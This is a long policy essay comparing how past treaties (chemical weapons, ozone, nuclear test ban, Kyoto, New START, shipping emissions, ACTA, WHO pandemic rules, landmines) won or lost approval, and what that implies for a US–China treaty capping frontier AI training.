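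Private companies bore an unusual burden because, for the first time in arms control, international inspectors could routinely visit civilian factories. Companies that handle large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals must report on them every year and accept at least one inspection. A member country that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge" inspection of any site.

Chemical companies nevertheless lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fred Webber, head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the opponents' worries, especially about trade secrets. It had then helped write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

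The chemical industry also stood to lose trade if the Senate rejected the convention. Members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and manufacturers estimated that this could put $600 million a year at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports, so companies may have cared as much about their reputation. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed ratification, suspected in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

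Enough other countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, whatever the Senate did. Rejecting it would have left the United States outside the treaty, facing trade restrictions and without a say in how it worked.

Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. According to the Congressional Record, he cited opposition to the treaty from four former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, and more than 50 generals, admirals and former officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Standoff Over Chemical Weapons Pact* (1997) reported that Clinton responded by bringing two Republicans, the former secretary of state James Baker and the retired general Colin Powell, to the White House to support the treaty. Republican senators could therefore find respected members of their party on either side.

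Both sides agreed that inspectors would not catch every violation. Opponents thought this made the treaty worse than no treaty, because it would create a false sense of security. Supporters replied that secret weapons programmes were legal without the treaty, which would ban them and let other countries demand an inspection.

The treaty's supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were unsure of winning. Seven months later, the treaty passed by 74 to 26, seven votes more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*.

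### The ozone layer: companies that changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent the next decade arguing that the evidence did not justify strict limits.

In 1986, DuPont and the main American industry group backed an international limit on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and environmentalists had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs at home. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, they wanted their European and Japanese competitors to face them too. DuPont could also hope to profit from substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

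The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. Governments reported their production and trade, and members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988.

DuPont supported a treaty to limit CFCs but not a ban on them. Ten days before the Senate vote, its chairman told senators that the science did not justify steep cuts. The company promised to stop making CFCs only after a NASA-led panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere. The treaty began with weak limits that industry could accept, and governments later tightened them into a near-complete ban as the evidence and the substitutes for CFCs improved.

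Support from manufacturers still mattered in a more partisan Senate. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, for a treaty amendment that phases down the climate-warming chemicals that replaced CFCs. American companies had patented newer replacements and stood to gain from a worldwide switch.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble DuPont in 1986 in some ways. They face growing pressure for rules at home, and they have endorsed some international cooperation without accepting a ban. But frontier models are their main business, and they have no substitute that is both safe and profitable. If researchers found a way to build one, those who owned the method might start lobbying for a treaty that required it.

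### The test ban: a vote that came too soon

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so ratifying would have turned an existing policy into a legal duty. No large industry stood to gain or lose. The people most affected were the scientists at the national laboratories, who would have had to keep the nuclear arsenal reliable indefinitely without setting off a bomb.

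A worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories would detect explosions from sound waves, tremors and radioactive particles, and members could ask for inspections once the treaty took effect. Critics said that very small tests might escape detection. Doubts about America's own weapons did more damage. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the arsenal was currently safe and reliable, but they could not promise that computer simulations would keep it so.

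Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later, where Helms refused to hold hearings on it. While Democrats publicly demanded action, the Republican senator Jon Kyl quietly gathered more than enough votes to defeat it. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, then offered to hold a vote within about two weeks, and Democrats accepted before counting their own support. By contrast, committees had held 13 hearings on the chemical weapons treaty over several years.

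When Democrats realised they would lose, Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting one. But cancelling the vote required every senator's agreement, and a few conservatives refused. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

More time might have produced conditions that reassured some Republicans, or it might have changed nothing, because Kyl's group had made up its mind before the debate. The United States did not resume testing after the vote, but other countries had no legal assurance that it would continue to refrain.

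Testimony from the people who build frontier models would probably carry similar weight in an AI debate. If AI companies' chief scientists told senators that they could no longer study dangerous behaviour or defend against foreign AI systems without training larger models, a treaty could fail for that reason, even if every senator believed that China would comply.

### Kyoto: the Senate spoke first

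The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrial countries. The United States would have had to cut its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 7 per cent below 1990 levels. China, India and other developing countries had no binding limits. Experts would review each country's emissions reports. Under rules agreed later, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period.

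The Senate set out its terms in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol. The Byrd–Hagel resolution, which passed 95 to 0, said the United States should not sign any agreement that limited its emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal, car and electricity companies, lobbied hard against binding limits. An allied group spent about $13 million on advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", but these started after the Byrd–Hagel vote, so they cannot explain it. Unions that feared losing jobs to countries without limits also opposed the treaty, and Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two sponsors, represented the coal state of West Virginia.

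The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, even though BP, Shell and Ford had by then left the Coalition. In notes for a meeting with the Coalition that year, the State Department said that Bush had rejected the treaty partly because of the group's advice. The notes may have been meant to flatter the Coalition, but they suggest that companies can stop a treaty by persuading only the president.

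Kyoto would also have been expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared published estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). For the United States, the Montreal Protocol's benefits came to about $3.6 trillion and its costs to $21 billion, while Kyoto's benefits came to $12 billion and its costs to $325 billion. Such figures depend on how much weight the economist gives to people living decades from now, and Kyoto's supporters saw it as a first step towards larger emissions cuts. Still, senators who saw these estimates could support Montreal and oppose Kyoto even without lobbying.

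An AI treaty that bound the United States and China at the same time would pass the first Byrd–Hagel test. It would have more trouble with the second, because the costs of limiting AI would start immediately, and there is no widely accepted estimate of how much danger the limits would prevent.

### Treaties that never get a vote

Since 1789, the Senate has approved more than 1,500 treaties and voted down only about 20. This record understates the difficulty of ratification, because presidents rarely submit treaties that they expect the Senate to reject, and Senate leaders rarely schedule votes on treaties that they expect to fail. Presidents have also withdrawn dozens of treaties on which the Senate never took a final vote, and one labour convention has been pending since 1949.

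The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been before the Senate since 1994. In 2012 supporters tried to revive it, with the backing of the navy, the oil industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. By July, 34 Republican senators had said they would vote against it, exactly enough to block it, and the attempt ended without a vote. Many of them objected on sovereignty grounds to an international authority that would control mining on the deep seabed and collect payments from it, and strong industry support did not overcome that objection.

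A treaty can fail over fears of outside interference even if it requires very little. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the 66 it needed. Supporters said it would require no change in American law, which had been a model for the convention. Opponents warned that a UN committee might interfere with parents who taught their children at home.

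A frontier AI treaty that lacked support would therefore be more likely to wait in committee than to lose a vote. A delay can be harder on the other parties than rejection. If China had agreed to a limit on training that would take effect only after the Senate consented, its companies would not know whether to prepare for it.

### What votes cost

Presidents can win votes with changes to the deal or with side payments, which are favours that have no legal connection to the treaty. Reservations change a country's duties to the treaty's other members, while the conditions that senators attach to their consent mostly govern how the president carries out the treaty.

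Reservations can make a treaty unacceptable to a president. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles with reservations that limited American duties to the League of Nations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. Woodrow Wilson had urged Democrats to reject this version, and enough of them did to defeat it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations, so senators attached conditions instead. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1996 version of the resolution of ratification had seven conditions and 11 declarations, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. By April 1997 the resolution had 28 agreed conditions, many of which addressed a particular fear. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* explains each condition. The last column of the table lists ways senators might adapt them to an AI treaty.

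| Fear | Condition in 1997 | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searches without a warrant | If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant | The same for data centres |
| Leaked trade secrets | Withhold half of US dues if an inspector leaks a company's secrets and keeps legal immunity | The same for leaked model weights or training methods |
| Evidence leaving the country | Only American laboratories may analyse samples taken in the United States | Inspectors may examine models and records only on American computers |
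| Rising dues | An annual limit of $25 million, with exceptions | A similar limit |
| Tolerance of cheating | If a serious violation lasts more than a year, the president must ask the Senate whether it still supports membership | The same, perhaps after a month |
| Harm to business | The president must certify every year that limits on the most dangerous chemicals do not significantly harm legitimate business | Hard to adapt |

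In 1997, a president could honestly certify that the Chemical Weapons Convention did no significant harm to legitimate companies, because they had little use for the most advanced chemical weapon agents. No president could honestly certify the same about a cap on AI training, because the cap is meant to stop legitimate companies from doing something profitable.

Senators need only a simple majority to attach a condition to a treaty, but two-thirds to approve the treaty. Opponents can therefore try to add a condition that the president cannot meet. Five of the 33 conditions proposed in 1997 were like this. One would have kept the United States out until Russia had ratified, and another until the president could certify high confidence that inspectors would detect violations. The Senate removed all five in separate votes. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats could remove such conditions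 without Republican help, though they would still need Republican votes to approve the treaty.

Clinton also made concessions outside the resolution. He promised to withdraw from the convention if chemical weapons continued to spread and threatened American security, according to Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force*. Lott then voted for the treaty. In the same month, Clinton agreed to merge the government's arms-control agency into the State Department, which Helms had wanted for years. Helms still voted no, but he let the treaty out of his committee so the full Senate could vote on it.

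Conditions that help a treaty win approval at home can also weaken it abroad. Congress did not pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, 18 months after the Senate vote. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no country this right. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics feared other governments would copy the exemption.

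In 1997 the Senate attached a condition to an arms-control treaty, declaring that it would treat any agreement that limited American arms "in a militarily significant way" as a treaty. It has attached the same statement to other arms-control treaties. Senators who wanted an AI agreement to require a two-thirds vote, rather than pass as an ordinary law, could cite this precedent. But a later Senate could ignore it, and supporters of the agreement could argue that general-purpose models are not weapons.

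New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia, came with the largest side payment in recent arms control. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the factories and laboratories that maintain American warheads. Jon Kyl, who had led the bargaining for the Republicans, still voted no. Both Republican senators from Tennessee, which has one of the main factories, voted yes.

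The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. The military's leaders and six Republican former secretaries of state had supported the treaty, so the money was only part of the reason. Timing also helped, because Democrats held 58 seats that month but only 53 in the Senate that met two weeks later.

### Why a hawk can pay less

Republican presidents have won approval for nuclear agreements with Moscow by wider margins than Democrats have.

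| Agreement | President who sought approval | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | No vote |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 |
| START II, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat), though Bush had negotiated it | 87–4 |
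| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 |

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that most senators cannot easily judge whether an arms treaty is good for the country, so they consider who is proposing it. Support from a president known as a hawk suggests that the treaty is sound because he would not normally make concessions to a rival, whereas a dove might support even a poor treaty.

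Suppose that out of 100 possible treaties, 50 would make the country safer and 50 would not. A hawkish president would propose 40 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. A dovish president would propose 45 good ones and 30 bad ones. A treaty proposed by the hawk therefore has a 40 in 45 chance of being good, or 89 per cent, while one proposed by the dove has a 45 in 75 chance, or 60 per cent. A senator who wants to be at least 75 per cent sure that a treaty is good would support only the hawk's.

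Now a hawkish senator reviews the dove's treaties and endorses 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 36 good treaties and 3 bad ones, so an endorsed treaty has a 92 per cent chance of being good. The endorsement wins over the undecided senator, so the hawk can ask for something in return. Kreps and her colleagues argue that doves can get treaties approved but usually have to make concessions to hawks, often on military spending.

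Ordinary party politics could produce a similar record. Most Democratic senators favour arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president starts with their votes and needs to persuade only his own party. There are also few treaties to compare, and the parties were further apart by 2010 than in 1972. But survey experiments, which aren't affected by senators' party loyalties, support the main idea. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in 2019 that Americans judged an imaginary president less harshly for a conciliatory policy if he was described as a hawk.

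In an AI debate, the most useful reputation for a president may be for wanting American companies to win. Donald Trump has that reputation, and Republicans who would suspect a Democrat's deal with Xi Jinping might accept his, but he would first have to change his mind about limits. A Democratic president would probably need endorsements from Republicans who wanted something in return, most obviously more money for military AI. Obama could fund new warhead factories without breaking the limits in New START. A president who won support for a training cap by expanding military AI might have to exempt the military from the cap, which would undermine it.

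### When a foreign government makes the threats

International shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would require ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay for their excess emissions, and the money would go into a fund to help with the switch.

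The framework needed formal adoption by two-thirds of the countries voting. It could then take effect without further approval by each government, because under the IMO's usual procedure, called tacit acceptance, members are bound unless they object by a deadline. An amendment fails only if a third of members object or if the objectors control half the world's merchant fleet.

A week before the October 2025 vote on adopting the IMO's greenhouse gas pricing framework, the US government said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025). It also threatened tariffs. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025).

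Several countries that had voted for the draft in April voted for the delay in October. Some delegates told Argus that "outside pressures" mattered more than concerns about the text. Governments also disagreed about other matters, including whether to replace tacit acceptance with explicit consent from each country, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. But if five of the 57 countries that voted for the delay had opposed it, the motion would have lost by 54 to 52, so the threats had to sway only a few governments to change the result. Even without the delay, the framework might not have won the two-thirds majority it needed.

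Some of the support soon came back. By spring 2026, 59 countries wanted to build on the agreed text and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five had returned to supporting the framework and ten had stopped abstaining. The 59 made up only 54 per cent of the countries that had taken a side. Meanwhile, the United States had asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

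The talks resumed in London and ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. The agency's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a divisive decision could make later work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments agreed on an outline for a new text to negotiate in April 2027. Its rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned.

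The outline is also weaker than the old text, which would have made companies pay into the fund. It leaves the new emissions targets open, and companies could meet them by investing in projects to clean up shipping, possibly at a profit. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that even this version might not find a majority. The threats gave opponents an extra year, which they used to change the proposal.

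Part of the shipping industry had wanted the original rules. German shipowners, who already face similar rules in the EU and Britain, supported a worldwide version so that their competitors would have the same costs, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). American CFC makers had reasoned the same way in 1986, but the US government sided with them and against the shipowners.

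The United States could put even more pressure on countries that joined an AI treaty it disliked, because many of them depend on American chips and cloud computing. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a treaty, they could use the same dependence to get reluctant countries to join. The dispute over tacit acceptance also suggests that governments could resist the adjustable compute cap in *Keep the Future Human*. They may tolerate automatic updates to technical rules but still demand a veto over updates that burden them heavily.

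### Where a frontier AI treaty would stand

The table compares these cases with a treaty between the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs. The last row is a forecast.

| Case | Cost to the United States | Industry | Rivals under the same limit? | Checks | President | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Low | Came to support it | Yes, with extra time for poorer countries | Reports, trade limits | In favour | 83–0 |
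| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low | In favour | Yes, if they joined | Inspections, including private plants | In favour, made many concessions | 74–26 |
| Test ban | Low at first, disputed later | Hardly involved | Yes | Sensors, inspections | In favour, asked for a delay | 48–51 |
| New START | Moderate | Hardly involved | Yes | Inspections, data exchange | In favour, promised $85 billion | 71–26 |
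| Kyoto Protocol | High | Mostly against | No | Reviewed reports | Signed it, never submitted it | No vote |
| Shipping framework | Moderate | Divided | Yes | Fuel and emissions records | Against, threatened supporters | Not adopted |
| Cap on AI training | Very high for a few companies | Probably against | Yes | Chip counts, devices still in development | Currently against | |

On cost and industry, a cap looks most like Kyoto, but it would bind China from the first day, which is a large advantage over Kyoto. Its checks would be about as intrusive as those for chemical weapons but far less tested. The chemical industry spent years trying out inspection rules before the Senate voted, and AI companies could do the same, perhaps starting with the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit. Senators would find it harder to dismiss the rules as unworkable if the companies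 had helped write them.

A milder agreement, such as a duty to report serious incidents, would stand closer to the treaties that passed.

A training cap differs most from the approved treaties in what the United States would have to give up. When the Senate voted on chemical weapons, the country was already destroying most of its own. New START cut an arsenal far larger than anyone planned to use, and DuPont could do without CFCs. A training cap would stop companies and the government from building something both still want, while investors are paying hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Senators usually win over opponents by adding conditions until a treaty requires little sacrifice, and doing that here would leave little of the cap.

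The chemical weapons treaty could also take effect without the United States, which put pressure on the Senate to ratify it. But a cap on frontier AI training would mean little without the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Senators would know that they could stop the whole agreement by voting no, so they could demand more concessions in exchange for their votes.

Evidence of harm could change this. Governments could measure the ozone hole, and DuPont gave up CFCs within days of a report that the damage had spread. The break-in at Hugging Face has already moved some companies and senators towards rules on incidents. But it did not show that larger models would escape human control, and if the Senate waits for proof of that, it might vote too late.

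## When have public campaigns changed the fate of a treaty?

Senators, officials and companies decided most of the fights over arms control and climate, but ordinary people were more involved in a few other treaty fights. Poles marched against a copyright treaty, home-schooling parents wrote to senators about a convention on disability, far-right activists campaigned online against a UN text on migration, and people who feared forced vaccination opposed new rules on pandemics. In the 1990s, another campaign helped create the treaty banning landmines.

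The copyright treaty is the clearest example of a public campaign stopping an agreement. In the other campaigns against an agreement, politicians who sided with the campaign often had their own reasons to object, so it is hard to say how much the campaign mattered. These cases are also well known partly because governments changed course. Campaigns that achieve nothing attract few researchers, so these examples can show how a campaign works but not how often one succeeds.

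| Agreement | Who had to approve it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | European Parliament, for the EU | Rejected in July 2012, with 39 for, 478 against and 165 abstentions |
| Disability convention | US Senate, for the United States | Failed in December 2012, with 61 for and 38 against (66 needed) |
| Migration compact | UN General Assembly | Endorsed in December 2018, with 152 for, 5 against and 12 abstentions |
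| Changes to the WHO's health regulations | Each government, which could opt out | In force for most countries since September 2025 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | World Health Assembly, then each country | Adopted in May 2025, not yet open for signature |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Each country | Signed by 122 countries in December 1997, in force since March 1999 |

### The copyright treaty

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set common standards for enforcing copyrights, patents and trademarks across borders. It covered fake medicines and handbags as well as films and music online. Governments negotiated it in secret from 2008 to 2010, and much of what the public knew came from leaks. Fortune's *How social media killed ACTA* (2012) attributes the later outcry to this secrecy and the vague text.

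According to Dür and Mateo (2014), a few citizen groups started the European campaign with little money and against strong business support for the treaty. *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* (Crespy and Parks) describes a coalition that digital-rights groups and sympathetic members of the European Parliament had built before the mass protests began.

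The mass protests began in Poland in January 2012, after the government announced that it would sign ACTA within days. Organisations working on human rights, privacy and open culture asked it to consult the public first, according to Krytyka Polityczna, and hackers attacked government websites. Poland signed anyway on 26 January. Thousands of people marched, 30,000 of them in Cracow, according to Iptegrity's *Polish protests force U-turn on ACTA*. About a week later the government promised to freeze ratification, AFP (2012) reported. By then the protests were spreading across the former Eastern Bloc and beyond.

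Some of the protesters' claims were wrong. One Polish Twitter user, quoted in Global Voices' *Poland* (2012), wrote that internet providers would have to monitor everything their users did, but the final text did not require this. A leaked draft had suggested that providers should have a policy of cutting off customers who repeatedly infringed copyright, but negotiators had removed this by the end of 2010. The technology site Ars Technica, in a passage copied on the blog vrypan (2012), called many of the opponents' claims "highly misleading or outright inaccurate".

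Other complaints were fair. The text encouraged providers and copyright owners to cooperate against piracy but did not say how. According to the European Parliament, David Martin, the member responsible for its report on ACTA, thought the text was vague enough to endanger civil liberties. EU officials replied that the treaty would not change European law (Associated Press, *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty*, 2012). They may have been right about the EU's obligations, but critics also worried about how a government might later use the vague wording.

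By July, five parliamentary committees had advised against ACTA and more than 2 million people had signed a petition, according to Jasserand's *European Parliament* (2012). The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, urged members to wait until the EU's highest court had ruled on the treaty, according to EurActiv's *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty*. Parliament rejected it on 4 July without waiting. Other countries could still have brought the treaty into force without the EU, but it needed six ratifications and only Japan ever ratified it.

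The campaign probably caused the European Parliament to reject ACTA. Farrand (2015) says the Parliament had fully supported the treaty two years earlier, and argues that lobbyists lose influence when voters start paying attention. No election took place in between, so a change of party control can't explain the reversal. But "fully supported" is a bit strong, since a November 2010 resolution welcoming the treaty passed by only 331 votes to 294. The campaign therefore started with many members on its side. The Parliament also had a fairly new power to reject trade agreements, which it had never used, and some members may have wanted to show that it would use it.

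Dür and Mateo find the outcome puzzling because the opponents had so few resources. It is less puzzling if joining in was cheap. Mancur Olson's argument that large groups stay unorganised assumes that taking part costs each member something, and an online signature costs almost nothing. (Marching through Cracow in January costs rather more.)

### The disability convention

The Home School Legal Defense Association, which had 85,000 members, campaigned hard against the UN convention on the rights of disabled people. Many members taught their children at home because they thought public schools had failed them. The association's Will Estrada said the treaty was really about "who was going to make decisions for children with disabilities", according to a news report copied on the blog bcfoley (2012).

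The association's main evidence was a case in Botswana in which a judge ordered four Seventh-day Adventist families to send their children to public schools, according to National Catholic Register's *Parents’ Rights Groups Lead Successful Fight to Stop U.N. Disabilities Treaty*. The judge had cited a different treaty, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but both treaties require governments to consider a child's best interests, so the association had some basis for connecting them. However, under the terms before the Senate, American courts could not have enforced the disability convention unless Congress passed a law, and the UN committee that oversees it can only make recommendations. The claim that the committee could take decisions away from American parents was therefore false.

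By the association's own count, members sent lawmakers between 8,000 and 20,000 letters and emails. Divided evenly, that is 80 to 200 for each senator. This is not a large number, although senators probably hear little from most voters about treaties.

Other factors had hurt the convention's chances before the final push. Most Republican senators had already said they would not take up a treaty in the short session after the November election, according to The Blaze's *Republicans Defeat Ratification of the U.N.'s 'Rights of Persons With Disabilities' Treaty* (2012). Thirty-six of them, enough to block the convention, had signed a letter saying so in September. Some may have objected only to the timing, but others distrusted the United Nations.

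A few senators changed sides. Jerry Moran of Kansas announced his support in May but voted no in December, and Thad Cochran of Mississippi voted yes, then switched to no during the roll call. If both had stayed in favour, the convention would still have been three votes short.

Fear of Republican primary voters could also explain why Republicans who were about to leave the Senate were more likely to support the convention. Three of the five who voted supported it, compared with five of the other 41 Republicans who voted. But these numbers are tiny, and the three departing supporters were among the party's moderates anyway.

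The convention also had famous Republican supporters, including former president George H. W. Bush and former Senate leader Bob Dole, a disabled veteran who came to the chamber to watch the vote. Similar endorsements had helped the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. This time Rick Santorum, a recent presidential candidate with a disabled child, had gone to the Capitol to ask Republicans to vote no, according to Bangor Daily News' *Senate GOP rejects international treaty to protect disabled* (2012). The campaign probably did more to keep wavering Republicans from voting yes than to create the opposition.

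### The migration compact

The Global Compact for Migration is a non-binding UN text with 23 objectives, such as better data and more legal routes for migrants. Austrian diplomats spoke for the EU in the negotiations. Every UN member except the United States approved the text in July 2018, but Austria withdrew on 31 October.

*Austria and the Global Compact on Migration* (Müller and Gebauer, 2021) traces how this happened. The leaders of the far-right Freedom Party, the junior partner in the governing coalition, at first considered the compact a technical matter of little political use. Far-right activists then began attacking it online. On 10 September the party's leader, Vice-Chancellor Heinz-Christian Strache, told a tabloid that he was "absolutely critical" of it. The party's politicians kept up the attack on Facebook. Of 159 posts that Müller and Gebauer examined, 98 presented the compact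 as a threat.

Cerulus and Schaart's *How the UN migration pact got trolled* gives a different order: Strache objected first, and the activist Martin Sellner then took up the theme. If so, the party was leading the online campaign instead of responding to it. Jakob Guhl of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism, found that German social media barely discussed the compact until mid-September, after Strache's remark, according to FES's *Too little, too late* (2019). This doesn't settle the matter, because German tweets are an imperfect guide to what an Austrian politician had been reading.

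Activists claimed that the compact would bring "limitless migration", which COMPAS's *Communication breakdown in Austria* calls baseless. The text reaffirms each state's right to set its own migration policy and lets states distinguish between legal and illegal migrants. Chancellor Sebastian Kurz, a conservative who had supported the compact as foreign minister, gave a more careful reason for staying out. He said Austria wanted to stop the text from becoming customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must. Many Austrian legal experts were unconvinced, but it is reasonable to ask how courts might one day treat a non-binding promise.

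The activists' influence was visible in Austria's official statement. Müller and Gebauer found that it departed from the UN's German translation and used phrases that had also appeared on right-wing websites, such as "planned migration" for "regular migration".

It is harder to show that the campaign changed Kurz's mind. A survey in November found that 49 per cent of Austrians supported staying out and 29 per cent disagreed, but by then the government had already made and publicly explained its decision. Guhl points out that German tweets about the compact rose eightfold after Austria's announcement, and concludes that political decisions shape the discussion online, "not vice versa". The jump is good evidence that Kurz drew attention to the compact, but it doesn't rule out earlier pressure on him. His party had previously copied the Freedom Party's demands on migration to win votes. The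 campaign seems to have given a government receptive to such demands something new to oppose.

Austria's decision mattered more abroad than the earlier American and Hungarian ones. Bart De Wever, who led Belgium's New Flemish Alliance, said his party became alarmed only when Austria, "the first 'normal country'", objected. Poland, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Latvia followed Austria, according to Global Observatory's *Global Compact for Migration* (2018).

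All four parties in Belgium's government had supported the UN migration compact, but De Wever's party withdrew its support in late October, according to CGTN's *Belgium left with minority government over UN migration pact dispute*. Brown Swan (2018) notes in *A Belgian conundrum* that an election was due in May and that the far-right Vlaams Belang had just won 13 per cent of the Flemish vote in provincial elections. Parliament nevertheless backed the compact by 106 votes to 36, according to Brussels Express' *Belgian Government down*. De Wever's party left the government, but Belgium still voted for the compact at the UN.

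The compact itself survived easily because the General Assembly can endorse a text by majority, so no single country can block it. It would have failed if it had been an EU treaty that needed every member state's approval.

### The WHO's pandemic rules

After Covid-19, governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated a new Pandemic Agreement and changes to the International Health Regulations, which already required countries to report dangerous outbreaks. Opponents in several countries claimed that the WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns and vaccinations. More than 150,000 people in Britain signed a petition for a referendum on the agreement, and Elon Musk wrote in 2023 that countries should not give up authority to the WHO.

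The claim was false about the final texts. A clause in the Pandemic Agreement explicitly denies the WHO any authority to change national laws or impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. But the claim had some basis in earlier proposals. In 2022 some governments suggested deleting the word "non-binding" from the regulations' definition of WHO recommendations, and having countries promise to follow them in an emergency. Negotiators dropped both proposals before the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the amended regulations in June 2024. Many governments would have rejected these proposals even without a campaign, but the clause on lockdowns looks very much like a response to the critics.

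In the United States, all 49 Republican senators asked President Biden in May 2024 to reject both the proposed pandemic treaty and the changes to the International Health Regulations. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO and the treaty talks, and that July his administration formally rejected the changes to the regulations. Italy rejected them too. Trump had first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, before governments had proposed a pandemic treaty, so the campaign against the two texts can't be the main reason for the American withdrawal.

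As in the shipping case, changes to the regulations bind every country that does not opt out (tacit acceptance), so campaigners had to persuade each government to opt out. They persuaded few, and the changes took effect in September 2025.

The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed a May 2026 deadline for the annex, and in November they were aiming to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

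A dispute between richer and poorer countries explains this delay better than public protest does. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear they would then share their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. At the September session, negotiators still disagreed over which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. The delay still helps opponents by giving them more time to organise before any parliament votes.

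### The landmine ban

Six charities and human-rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were discussing mines at the UN, but the talks required consensus, so any country could block a ban. The talks ended in May 1996 with only modest restrictions.

That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. Campaigners had already won over officials in several medium-sized countries. Belgium had passed the first national ban in 1995, and Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty. At the final talks in Oslo, governments could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and campaigners attended as observers. The Clinton administration asked for an exception for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did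 not sign.

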